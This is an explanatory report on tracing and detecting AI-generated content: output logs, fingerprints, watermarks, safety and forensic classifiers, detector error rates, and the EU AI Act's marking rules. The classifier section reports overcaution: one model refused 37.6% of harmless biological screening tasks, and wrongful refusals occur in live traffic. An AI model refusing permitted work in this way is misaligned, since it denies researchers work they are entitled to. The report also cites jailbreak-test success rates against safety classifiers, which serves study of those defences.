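At least one AI company has built such a search for its own outputs. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes internal reverse-image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora, its video generator, "with high accuracy". The company had built similar systems for ChatGPT's pictures and the first version of Sora. OpenAI gives no error rates. It closed the Sora product in April 2026. Many Sora videos also had a visible moving watermark with the creator's name, so a viewer could sometimes identify the creator without a search.

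### From a watermark to an account

Krishna and colleagues point out that a provider can search only its own log. Someone who finds a suspicious picture would therefore have to ask every provider, and most have no reason to answer a stranger. But if the picture of the flooded high street carries OpenAI's watermark, the police know which company to ask, and OpenAI can search its records for the picture and the account that requested it.

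The two methods also make different mistakes. Suppose a log search wrongly matches 1% of human-written texts and a watermark detector wrongly flags 0.01%. If these errors are independent, only one human-written text in a million will trigger both. Independence is a reasonable assumption for ordinary human writing, because a log search depends on what a text says and a watermark detector depends on a secret key. The assumption fails for human-written texts that the model has repeated, since a copied passage could be in the log and also contain some marked words.

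The chain from a watermark to an account can break in several places:

- *The mark contains no identity.* Claude's watermark doesn't identify a user or a chat, so Anthropic would have to find the text in its stored outputs, if it still had them. A passage that many users received in similar form might lead to several accounts.
- *The provider has deleted the output.* Krishna and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for 30 days even if users had opted out of having their history saved. If somebody generates a fake picture in March and posts it just before an election in May, a 30-day log no longer contains it, though the watermark may still be readable.
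- *The provider never stored it.* Some business customers, such as hospitals or law firms, may have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their outputs.
- *The account belongs to another company.* The provider's records then lead to an app, and only the app's own records can lead to a person.
- *The model ran on someone's own computer.* No provider has any record of the output, and there may be no watermark either.

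An investigation can also start from the account. If a safety classifier flags a request for a fake bank letter, staff can look at what else the account has requested and whether other accounts share its payment details. They don't need a watermark or a copy of the letter found in circulation. This is the only practical route when the user never publishes the output.

But investigators can start from an account only if something about it looks suspicious. A request for a picture of a flooded street is harmless in itself, and becomes a problem only when someone posts the picture as news. The investigation then has to start from the picture.

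### The argument over keeping outputs

The case for keeping outputs is strongest when there is a victim. If someone uses an AI system to imitate a woman's voice and defraud her parents, the recording may be the only lead, and a provider that has deleted its copy can't help the police find the account that generated it. Records can also clear an innocent person, for instance by showing that their account received nothing like the recording.

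The argument against keeping output logs is that nearly all outputs have nothing to do with any crime. A log of everything a chatbot wrote would contain advice about illnesses, divorces and debts, and much of that advice would repeat what users had confided. Employees could misuse the log, hackers could steal it and courts could demand it.

A search service creates a further risk even if nobody steals the log. Someone who suspects that a colleague asked a chatbot to draft a resignation letter could submit a plausible draft and see whether it matched. Krishna and colleagues recommend several precautions:

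- admitting only trusted users, such as teachers, who agree not to misuse the service
- answering only yes or no, without showing the stored text
- limiting the number of searches
- removing private details or adding random noise

These precautions protect users from outsiders but not from the provider itself.

Puccetti argues that storing every output would prevent users from exercising their right to erasure under EU data protection law. But Krishna and colleagues think that detecting AI text is a good enough reason to override deletion requests temporarily, because otherwise people could erase the evidence. That may be persuasive for an account already under investigation, but it is much less so for millions of people whose texts the provider would keep in case a teacher asked about one of those texts.

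Privacy concerns can also make tracing less effective. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, report that Anthropic's watermark drew accusations of surveillance even though it contains no information about users. They warn that people who feel watched will reword their text to avoid detection, which weakens the watermark for everyone.

### Keeping less

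A provider can keep outputs for a short time by default and for longer only when it has a specific reason, such as a complaint or a flagged account. This would protect most users but wouldn't help with a fake picture that surfaces after two months. The provider could delete the full copy of a picture early and keep its fingerprint with the account number for longer.

Fingerprints reveal less than a full log if someone steals them, because a 64-bit fingerprint contains little information about a picture. Puccetti says that they avoid the privacy problems of a full log, but anyone with access to the database and a copy of the picture could still find out which account made it. A fingerprint linked to an account therefore needs protection too.

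Text is harder to match. The provider could store only a cryptographic hash of each output, but changing one comma would prevent a match. It could instead hash every sequence of eight consecutive words. If someone replaced 10% of the words at random, about 43% of the sequences would remain intact, plenty to match a long text. After replacing 25%, only about 10% would remain, and a thorough rewording might leave none. Vectors that represent meaning work better for matching reworded text, but for the same reason they reveal something about what the text said.

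The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* treats logs and fingerprints as an optional addition to other marks. Providers that sign the code and keep such records must store only outputs, let users control what is logged and how long it is kept, and delete the records once they have served their purpose. These rules protect ordinary users well, but someone who plans to deceive people can presumably choose the shortest retention period. Because the logs leave out prompts, they also can't show that a student wrote an essay that Claude proofread.

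A log is easier to justify when everyone involved knows about it and its purpose is narrow. Puccetti expects schools to use self-contained AI systems whose logs teachers can read, for example during exams. A teacher could then see how a student had used the system without having access to the student's chatbot use at home, though the student could still use another chatbot.

### Counting AI text without identifying it

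Some questions can be answered without tracing anyone. A university may want to know what share of its students' essays comes from a chatbot without accusing any particular student. Han and Hashimoto designed a watermark for this purpose that is deliberately too weak to identify any single text as AI-generated.

Their approach resembles a survey technique for sensitive questions, in which chance determines some of the answers. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the researchers know how chance affects the total and can correct for it.

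The watermark colours whole responses green or red, instead of single tokens. The software generates a complete response and computes its colour with a secret key. It always accepts a green response but accepts a red one only with a probability of e^(−ε), and otherwise tries again. The number ε sets the strength of the mark. If q(y) is the probability of a response y with the watermark and p(y) the probability without it, the method guarantees that

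e^(−ε) p(y) ≤ q(y) ≤ e^ε p(y).

If ε = 1 and half of all possible responses are green, about 73% of marked responses will be green, compared with 50% of other texts. A green essay is therefore weak evidence. If a teacher thought there was a 50% chance that the chatbot wrote it, the colour would raise this to only 59%. But if 5,693 of 10,000 essays are green, the university can estimate the chatbot's share as

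(0.5693 − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.5) ≈ 30%.

In Han and Hashimoto's tests on web text with ε = 1, the estimates were typically off by about 4 percentage points. With only 100 essays, they were off by about 11 points, even with a stronger mark (ε = 2). The main drawback is having to generate about 1.5 responses, on average, for each one delivered.

The guarantee covers single texts, so it gets weaker for someone who publishes many. If a blogger posts 100 marked articles, about 73 will be green instead of the 50 expected without the watermark, a z-score of 4.6. Anyone with the key could then be fairly confident that the blogger uses the chatbot.

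## Classifiers that block harm and classifiers that guess origin

Watermarks, signed metadata and logs help people trace an output that already exists. They can't stop a system from producing something dangerous, and they are no use for content from a system that adds no mark and keeps no records. Two kinds of classifier help fill these gaps. A safety classifier checks whether a request or an output is harmful, and can block it before harmful content reaches the user. A forensic detector estimates whether finished content is AI-made, usually after it has begun to circulate.

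Whether a text is harmful and whether an AI wrote it are independent judgements. Claude can write a harmless birthday poem, and a chemist can write harmful notes on making nerve gas without using AI.

### Where a safety classifier sits

A provider can place a safety classifier at any of these points, or at several:

- *On the prompt.* This is the cheapest place to stop a request, because the main model hasn't done any work yet. But a prompt such as "continue the story" reveals little about what the answer will contain.
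- *During generation.* The classifier reads the answer as it appears and can stop it partway. This suits chatbots that show their answers word by word, but the classifier has to judge unfinished sentences.
- *On the finished output.* The classifier sees the whole text or picture, but the user has to wait for its verdict.

*Permission Denied* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, reports that Claude Fable 5 comes with classifiers for dual-use topics, meaning knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. When they flag a request, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, so a flagged request doesn't always end in a refusal. Other models do refuse requests, but their refusals reach the customer's software as ordinary completed answers, and a program that doesn't read the answer may not detect the refusal.

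### Wrongful refusals and computing costs

A safety classifier typically produces a score, and the provider chooses the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic published figures for this trade-off in January 2025, for its Constitutional Classifiers system. The company wrote down which kinds of content to allow and forbid, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. In a test with 10,000 artificial prompts designed to extract forbidden information, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%.

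A version from January 2026 screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Anthropic reported that this version refused 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a service with ten million exchanges a day would still refuse 5,000 of them daily, many probably wrongly.

Such averages can hide much higher rates in particular fields. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, though it is unclear whether the model itself or a separate classifier refused. If one sequence in a hundred were a toxin, about 98% of refusals at these rates would be for harmless sequences. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences in either group, so the burden on biologists depends heavily on the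 model they use.

Block rates are harder to compare than rates of wrongful refusal, because someone has to decide which answers were harmful. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used two AI judges from different model families to assess the same kinds of behaviour. The judges largely agreed on how often models refused harmless requests but differed substantially on how often models complied with harmful ones. For instance, a partial answer with a safety warning could count as a success or a failure.

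The computation a classifier adds depends on its size relative to the main model. The work per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A classifier with 7 billion parameters that reads everything would therefore add about 10% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model, but could double that of a 7-billion-parameter one.

It also takes up memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that WildGuard, a classifier of that size, didn't fit on the same graphics processor as the models whose answers it classified, so the experiment generated all the answers first and ran WildGuard afterwards. A chatbot provider can't make its users wait like that, so it needs more hardware or a smaller classifier.

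### How forensic detectors read text

A forensic detector has no key to check for, so it looks for ways in which AI writing tends to differ from human writing. A simple text detector runs the text through a language model and averages the log-probabilities of its tokens:

L = (1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives to token xₜ after the preceding ones. If "overcast" had a probability of one half, it would contribute −0.69, while "nubilous", at one in a million, would contribute −13.8. Language models mostly choose likely words, so the detector flags texts with a high average. It can also flag conventional prose written by people, who choose likely words too.

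More refined methods try to correct for this. Binoculars, for example, compares how improbable a text is under one language model with how improbable another model's predictions are under the same model. An odd prompt can make any answer look improbable, and the comparison partly cancels this out. Other detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of text to tell human writing from AI writing. They can pick up subtler patterns, but also irrelevant ones, such as a topic that is more common in the AI examples.

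Most detectors return only a label and a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) contrasts this with plagiarism software, which can show the passage a student copied. A student accused by an AI detector has no such evidence to dispute.

### A statistical test and a learned guess

The designer of a text watermark can calculate its false positive rate without testing it on any text. The developer of a forensic detector has to measure the rate, because nobody has a formula for how people write. This means running the detector on texts known to be written by people and counting the false alarms. If it wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 news articles, its false positive rate on similar articles is probably close to 0.1%, but its rate on job applications could be very different.

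*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found such differences when it used one threshold for several kinds of text, and concluded that each group of writers needs its own calibration. For example, with invented figures, an overall rate of 1% could be the average of 0.2% for encyclopaedia entries, 0.3% for news and 2.5% for product reviews, with equal numbers of each. The developer could truthfully advertise the 1% even though reviewers faced a rate 2.5 times as high.

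A test of music detectors shows how large the shift can be. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) trained nine detectors on a collection of human and AI-generated tracks. Five of them were 99.5–99.8% accurate on other tracks from the same collection and flagged hardly any human music. The researchers then ran the detectors on 8,672 human tracks from a different archive, all uploaded before 2010. The best of those five wrongly flagged about 20% of these tracks, and the other four flagged more than 40%.

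A forensic detector's accuracy can also change when a new AI model comes out, since the model's text may lack the patterns the detector was trained to recognise. A new model can weaken a watermark too, for instance if its output has lower entropy, but this doesn't affect how often unmarked human text triggers the watermark detector.

The contrast is less sharp for pictures, because Google also relies on samples of unmarked pictures to set SynthID's false positive rate. But SynthID looks for a pattern that Google designed to be rare in ordinary pictures, whereas a forensic detector must rely on whatever traces a generator leaves.

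### Text detectors since 2023

OpenAI released a forensic detector for text in January 2023. By the company's own figures, it flagged 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones. If half the essays in a set were AI-written, a flagged essay would have had a 74% chance of being AI-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

In the same year, Liang and colleagues tested seven other detectors on essays Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English exam. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated, while the detectors rarely flagged texts by native speakers. A likely reason is that people writing in a second language use a smaller range of words and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection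 to schools, responded that it had found a significant difference only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), a much larger study, used 135,389 documents from an editing service for academics. Each document had two versions, a non-native speaker's original and the same text edited by a native speaker. The researchers ran 13 openly available detectors on both versions. The table shows the results of five detectors on documents from 2018–2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot, so nearly every flag is an error.

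| Detector | Basis of its verdict | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Average probability of the tokens | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RADAR | Training on examples | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Shape of the model's probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Training on examples | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same editing made some detectors more likely to flag the text as AI-generated and others less likely, although the author and the content hadn't changed. The detectors' results therefore depended partly on style. For nine of the detectors, however, editing changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point, which makes little practical difference.

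These results don't show that detectors treat non-native writers worse than native ones, since the study had no documents by native authors. The rates near 100% probably also reflect default thresholds that don't suit academic prose. And Binoculars' near-perfect score is only half of what a school would need to know, because a detector that never flagged anything would score just as well. (One of the researchers works for the editing service, but the company doesn't obviously benefit from the mixed results.)

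Commercial detectors did better in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled application essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". When the researchers counted the label "mixed" as a sign of AI use too, Pangram made far more errors and GPTZero only somewhat more. When they also lowered GPTZero's confidence threshold, its false positive rate rose about tenfold.

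If a student wrote an essay and had Claude polish it, the correct label would be "mixed". A school that wants to catch partial AI use has to rely on that verdict, which is less reliable than the detectors' others. Judging each sentence separately doesn't solve the problem. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites a study in which detectors did poorly on short segments, on texts where a person and an AI system took turns, and on AI sentences that people had edited.

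### Deezer's labels for AI music

Forensic detection has worked on a large scale in music. The streaming service Deezer has screened uploads since the beginning of 2025 and labelled AI-generated music since June of that year. Most listeners can't tell the difference themselves. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 97% of participants failed to distinguish two AI songs from a real one.

Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Deezer detected over 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. These tracks stay available, but Deezer doesn't recommend them. They account for 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically an attempt to collect royalties without real listeners. Deezer doesn't pay royalties for streams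 it identifies as fraudulent.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Deezer's researchers, explains one of the traces such a detector can use. Many music generators first create a song in compressed form, and a decoder network then expands it into a sound wave. The decoder often does this by inserting zeros between the values and smoothing the result. Inserting the zeros copies the signal's frequency pattern into higher frequencies, including the strong peak it usually has at zero. If the signal has f values per second and a layer expands it k times, the peaks appear at

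0, f, 2f, 3f and so on, up to kf/2.

For example, expanding a signal from 1,000 to 8,000 values per second puts peaks at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz. Encodec, an open decoder, expands its signal by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2 in turn, or 320 times in total, which produces 161 peaks.

The positions of these peaks depend on the decoder's design, and its training makes no difference to them. The researchers confirmed this by training one design four times, with three different music collections and two different random starting points for one of them. The peaks appeared in the same places each time. The detector finds them as follows:

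1. It averages the track's frequencies over time, which blurs the melody but leaves the constant peaks.
2. It subtracts the background level around each frequency, so that the peaks stand out.
3. It keeps a band in which the music itself interferes little, such as 5,000–16,000 hertz.
4. It multiplies the value at each frequency by a learned weight and adds up the results to decide whether the track is AI-generated.

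In one test, the detector wrongly flagged only 0.03% of real tracks. It correctly flagged every track from the versions of Suno and Udio, two popular music generators, that the researchers had used to train it. It also flagged at least 99.9% of tracks from two older versions of Suno that were not in its training data, but only 39.83% from another version of Udio. The researchers suspect that Udio had changed its decoder.

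An earlier detector from the same laboratory had a similar weakness. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, found that it was 99.8% accurate on familiar decoders but detected almost nothing from unfamiliar types. It seemed to label audio "real" whenever it found no familiar trace, so its score couldn't serve as a percentage of AI content in a song. Simple changes to the sound, such as a different speed or pitch, can also hide the traces from many detectors.

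Liu and colleagues included their own trained version of Deezer's published method in their benchmark. It outperformed the other detectors on the unfamiliar human music, correctly labeling 94.4% of the tracks "real", perhaps because it too tends to label uncertain cases "real". But it was unreliable on music from generators that the researchers had left out of its training, and it missed 36.8% of human compositions that an AI system had remixed.

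Deezer's production tool may do better because, according to *ismir25 ai music detector* (Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues), it has further, unpublished layers. Deezer (2026) puts the tool's accuracy at 99.8% and explains that it may miss 2 in 1,000 AI tracks. That figure doesn't measure how many human tracks the tool flags. If Deezer receives 90,000 human tracks a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mislabel 90 of them as AI.

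Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) warn in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that such errors can irreparably harm a musician's income and reputation. They want people to review the detector's results before anyone acts on them, and they want platforms to explain which kinds of AI involvement a label covers. They also say that detectors need retraining to cover new generators, though theirs takes less than five minutes to train.

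### What each adds to a watermark

A safety classifier can help prevent harm that a watermark can't, such as a poisoner's private use of a chatbot's instructions. It is much less useful for the picture of the flooded high street, because the request for that picture is harmless.

A forensic detector can check content that has no watermark, such as a song from a generator that doesn't watermark its output or a picture from an open-weight model. Puccetti therefore recommends watermarks and metadata as the main methods for general-purpose text systems, with forensic detection as a possible supplement.

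How far to rely on a forensic classifier depends on the consequences of an error. Deezer can correct a wrong label, and its estimate of how much AI music it receives doesn't depend on any single track. A school deciding whether to punish a student has only one essay to judge from. It should treat a forensic flag as a reason to ask for drafts or talk to the student, and never as sufficient proof of cheating.

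## What the law requires and what providers have deployed

Until August 2026, AI companies could mostly decide whether to mark what their systems produced. OpenAI kept its text watermark unreleased for years, while Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). On 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act began to apply, requiring companies that offer generative AI in the EU to mark its outputs.

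### Article 50(2)

The article requires providers of AI systems that generate sound, pictures, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and to make sure that people can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explains that a mark without an available detector doesn't comply, so a provider that watermarked every picture but kept the detector to itself would break the law.

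The marks and detectors must also have four qualities, which the Commission interprets roughly as follows:

- *Effectiveness*: people can use the system to distinguish the provider's output from other content.
- *Reliability*: it does this accurately for unaltered content of all the kinds that the provider's AI produces.
- *Robustness*: it still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
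- *Interoperability*: detection works across different companies' systems, whichever marking method each of them uses.

No watermark fully achieves all four qualities, and the theorem by Zhang and colleagues suggests that none could withstand every attacker. The Act requires these qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a provider can't use a lack of staff as an excuse. But providers don't have to use methods that aren't on the market yet, and "state of the art" means accepted good practice, which may lag behind the latest research. The unforgeable text watermark that Lin and colleagues designed probably goes well beyond what the law now requires.

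National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, together with the EU's AI Office for the systems it supervises, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

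### Marks for machines and labels for people

Article 50(5) requires providers to give people this information clearly, at the latest when they first encounter the content. The Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone opens the detector to check an item, although the wording seems to call for a visible label. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", because someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

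A separate duty requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally, to visibly label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that the duty does not apply to text if a person has genuinely reviewed it and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper may therefore print a carefully edited article by Claude without a label, even though the text still contains the watermark.

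The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. If a private individual asks ChatGPT for the picture of the flooded high street and posts it as news, the Act doesn't require them to label it, although other laws may apply. OpenAI still has to mark the picture. Ball's criticism is therefore strongest for fakes that private individuals post, where the hidden mark may be the only disclosure the Act requires.

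### What providers don't have to mark

Paul, Weiss, another law firm, lists three exemptions from Article 50(2): systems that assist with standard editing, systems that don't substantially alter the user's input, and systems used to detect or prosecute crime. Standard editing includes correcting spelling and grammar, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*.

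The editing exemption fits the technology well, because a proofread essay contains too few of the model's own word choices for a detector to find a watermark. But the same chatbot may correct commas in one reply and write a whole essay in the next, so the simplest option for its provider is to leave the watermark on all the time and accept that it will be faint in proofread text, as Anthropic does.

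The Commission also places some kinds of output outside the article altogether:

- source code, including comments that are an integral part of it
- very short outputs, such as single words or picture captions
- messages between machines that no person sees
- a model's intermediate reasoning
- certain technical documents that stay inside a company, such as engineering designs

Open-source AI *systems* must comply with Article 50 like any others, but a developer that publishes only a *model* has no duty under it. The Commission encourages such developers to build in a mark, but the duty falls on whoever turns the model into an app. In the 2025 survey of 50 image generators, apps built on other companies' models were among those that most often left out marks, so authorities will have to deal with many small providers instead of a few model developers. When someone runs a downloaded model privately,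 there may be no provider with a duty to mark the output.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The law doesn't specify how providers should mark AI-generated outputs. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June 2026, sets out measures they can use. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance. Other providers have to convince the authorities that their own methods are good enough.

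By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. Those that signed the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. The total is a poor guide to how much AI content the code covers, because it also counts Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council. Stability AI, Runway, Luma, Suno and Udio, all makers of well-known picture, video or music generators, are not on the list. Any of them that offer their systems in the EU must still comply with the Act.

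### Which marks the code requires

The drafters concluded that no single method currently achieves all four qualities for most media, so signatories generally have to combine two.

| Content | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, sound and video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF | Required | Required, unless the text is very short |
| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens, such as a chat reply | Not required | Required |
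| Very short free-form text | Not required | Not required |

One method is enough where the output can't leave a closed product, such as a car's navigation system. A signatory may also replace the two layers with a single new method if it can prove that the method works at least as well.

Signatories must try to preserve any metadata already on a file that a user uploads for editing. This would prevent some of the conflicts between metadata and watermarks that Nemecek and colleagues describe, because the edited file would keep the record of its AI origin. Signatories must also forbid users to remove metadata marks, and may not offer tools designed to get around the marking. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough, because a ban on removal would conflict with the licence.

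Under the code, fingerprints and output logs are optional, and a signatory can't rely on them alone. This limit is sensible because outsiders can't search such records. The code creates no general commitment to store prompts.

Forensic detectors are optional too. The drafters didn't consider them mature enough to meet the legal requirements, and signatories that offer one may restrict its results to verified experts.

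### Free detectors, with an exception for text

Each signatory must offer a free detector for every kind of mark it uses. If the public may see the content, the public must have access to the detector. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but some users, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, are always exempt.

For free-form text, signatories may limit the watermark detector to such verified experts, because its results are less reliable and could mislead people. The restriction must end once better methods become standard. Until then, a school can check a student's essay, but the student can't independently check it before handing it in or after an accusation.

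Another measure gives the student some protection by requiring signatories to provide detection results, on request, as a signed file with the time of the check and a hash of the content. The student could then confirm that the school had tested the right version of the essay. A record like this would also have helped The Intercept, which couldn't reconstruct why Gemini gave three different answers about one picture. Where technically feasible, signatories must also say whether the result comes from metadata, a watermark or a forensic detector.

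The service must delete uploads as soon as the check is finished, apart from minimal technical records. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise old marks. If it closes down without providing a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities.

### One check for several companies' marks

Someone with a suspicious picture may now have to try several companies' detectors. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make this easier, and they can choose between several approaches:

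- a common interface, through which one checking tool can send a query to many detectors
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector that any signatory can join
- another solution that achieves comparable results

Querying many detectors raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking a text against many keys does. With 20 text detectors that each have a false positive rate of 1% and make independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 18%. A shared service would therefore need stricter thresholds than each company uses alone. A signpost avoids most of this problem by directing the user to one detector. However, anyone can read a signpost, which probably makes it easier to remove or imitate than a mark with a secret key. The code requires that such a solution not weaken the content's other watermarks.

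### Whether the code should set an error threshold

The code doesn't set a maximum error rate, but signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples, including content of different lengths and content their own system didn't produce. They must also test their marks against a long list of changes, such as screenshots, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. They may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

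Without a numerical standard, an authority will find it hard to prove that a provider has fallen short, and providers can choose tests that suit them. Rijo reports that OpenAI's text detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Anthropic hasn't published a detection rate or a false positive rate for Claude. Both companies have signed the same code, but a teacher can't tell from this whether a flag from Anthropic's detector is more reliable than one from OpenAI's.

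The argument against setting a required detection rate is that it would have to apply to very different media. SynthID-O missed hardly any altered pictures in Google's tests. If the code required every mark to do as well, providers would have to stop marking text, while a target that text could meet would be far too easy for pictures. Even for text, the detection rate depends on whether the test uses stories or lists of dates. A fixed target could also encourage providers to optimise for one test and ignore other conditions.

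These objections are good arguments against a minimum detection rate, but much weaker against a maximum false positive rate. A provider can reach almost any false positive rate by raising its detector's threshold, if it accepts missing more marks. Suppose the scores of OpenAI's marked passages follow a bell curve with the same spread as those of unmarked text. An 80% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate then implies an average z of about 3.2. To reduce the false positive rate to 0.01%, OpenAI would have to raise the threshold from 2.3 to 3.7, and would catch only about 29% of the passages.

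Such a detector would be poor at measuring how much AI text is in circulation, but much safer for a school to use. The code could set a maximum false positive rate for detectors used to judge individuals, and wait for agreed tests before setting requirements for detection rates. It could also require signatories to publish both rates. At present, they must give their compliance documents to the authorities on request, but no measure requires them to publish error rates.

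### China and California

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content have applied since September 2025. They require visible labels in many cases and hidden labels in a file's metadata, and they encourage but do not require watermarks. A provider that gives a user a copy without the visible label, at the user's request, must make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it and must keep a log for at least six months of who received it.

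In China, a log makes up for a missing visible label by allowing the person who received the content to be traced. The European code doesn't require logs and mainly limits what providers may do with them. The Chinese rule is more useful for investigating a deceptive picture, but it also requires providers to keep records about people who may have wanted an unlabelled copy for a harmless reason.

Barnes & Thornburg report that California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as Article 50(2). The Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and sound, and to offer a free public detector. It doesn't cover text, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's text watermarks are a response to European law.

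Amendments passed in 2025 postponed the start from January to August 2026 and added further duties, which are due to take effect in 2027 and 2028. From 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find. From the same year, sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required disclosures, which goes further than the EU's rules for open models. From 2028, new cameras sold in California must offer a way to record provenance data.

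### What the main providers have deployed

By early December 2026, the largest providers' watermarks covered the following:

| Provider | Watermarked content | Who can check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Pictures, sound, video and Gemini's text | Anyone, for pictures and video |
| OpenAI | Pictures since May, sound since July | Anyone |
| OpenAI | Text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and from other companies' apps that opt in | Researchers first |
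| Anthropic | Text from 19 Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations |

Google started before other providers and had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May. It opened its SynthID detector to the public on 7 October. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also released its text watermark as open-source software, which other developers can add to their own models.

OpenAI's picture watermark also predates the law. On 31 July, OpenAI extended SynthID to sound, added sound to its public checking tool and let developers run the same checks from their own software. Its text watermark, textGrain, followed in October. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that textGrain also covers Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The law doesn't require marks in source code, so the watermark matters mainly for the explanations Codex writes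 around the code. OpenAI is giving researchers access to the detector first.

OpenAI lets developers decide whether to turn textGrain on. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds a generative app can rely on the model developer's mark but remains responsible for complying. A Dublin start-up that leaves textGrain off would have to mark its app's text another way.

Anthropic chose to mark text worldwide because, it said in August, it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". This helps detection, because an essay that Claude writes in Boston still carries the mark when somebody reads it in Berlin. But people outside the EU get a watermark that their own laws don't require and that they can't turn off.

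In August, Anthropic also promised a detection service "soon". It is now in private preview for organisations such as regulators, media and schools, and for selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. On 20 November, Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test a text. Anthropic plans to widen access but has given no date. But anyone can use its free tool to check a file for Claude's Content Credentials.

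It is less clear how Anthropic's files fit the code. When Claude produces a PDF, the text can carry a watermark and the file can carry a signed record, which together provide the two layers the code requires. For PNG and JPEG files, Anthropic mentions only the signed record. A signed record alone may be enough for a chart that Claude draws by writing an ordinary plotting script, since the Commission excludes the results of simple data processing. It would be harder to defend for an illustration, for which the code also requires a watermark.

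### The end of the transition period

Systems on the EU market before 2 August had four more months to comply under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament (2026) adopted on 16 June. As Ball notes, this transition period covered most of the chatbots and image generators people were using that summer.

Anthropic's list of supported models shows the effect. A version from before 10 November listed only one of three kinds of marking for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. By early December, all four had text watermarks in Anthropic's own products and through its cloud partners.

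The transition period ended on 2 December, so older systems now have to mark their output too. When Rijsbosch and colleagues tested popular image and video tools in September, many may still have been within that period, so a missing mark wasn't necessarily a violation. If the same tools gave the same results today, the two files with no machine-readable signal would be hard to reconcile with the Act, and signatories whose files had only metadata would have to explain why they left out the second layer.

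## How watermarks, classifiers and logs work together in a released system

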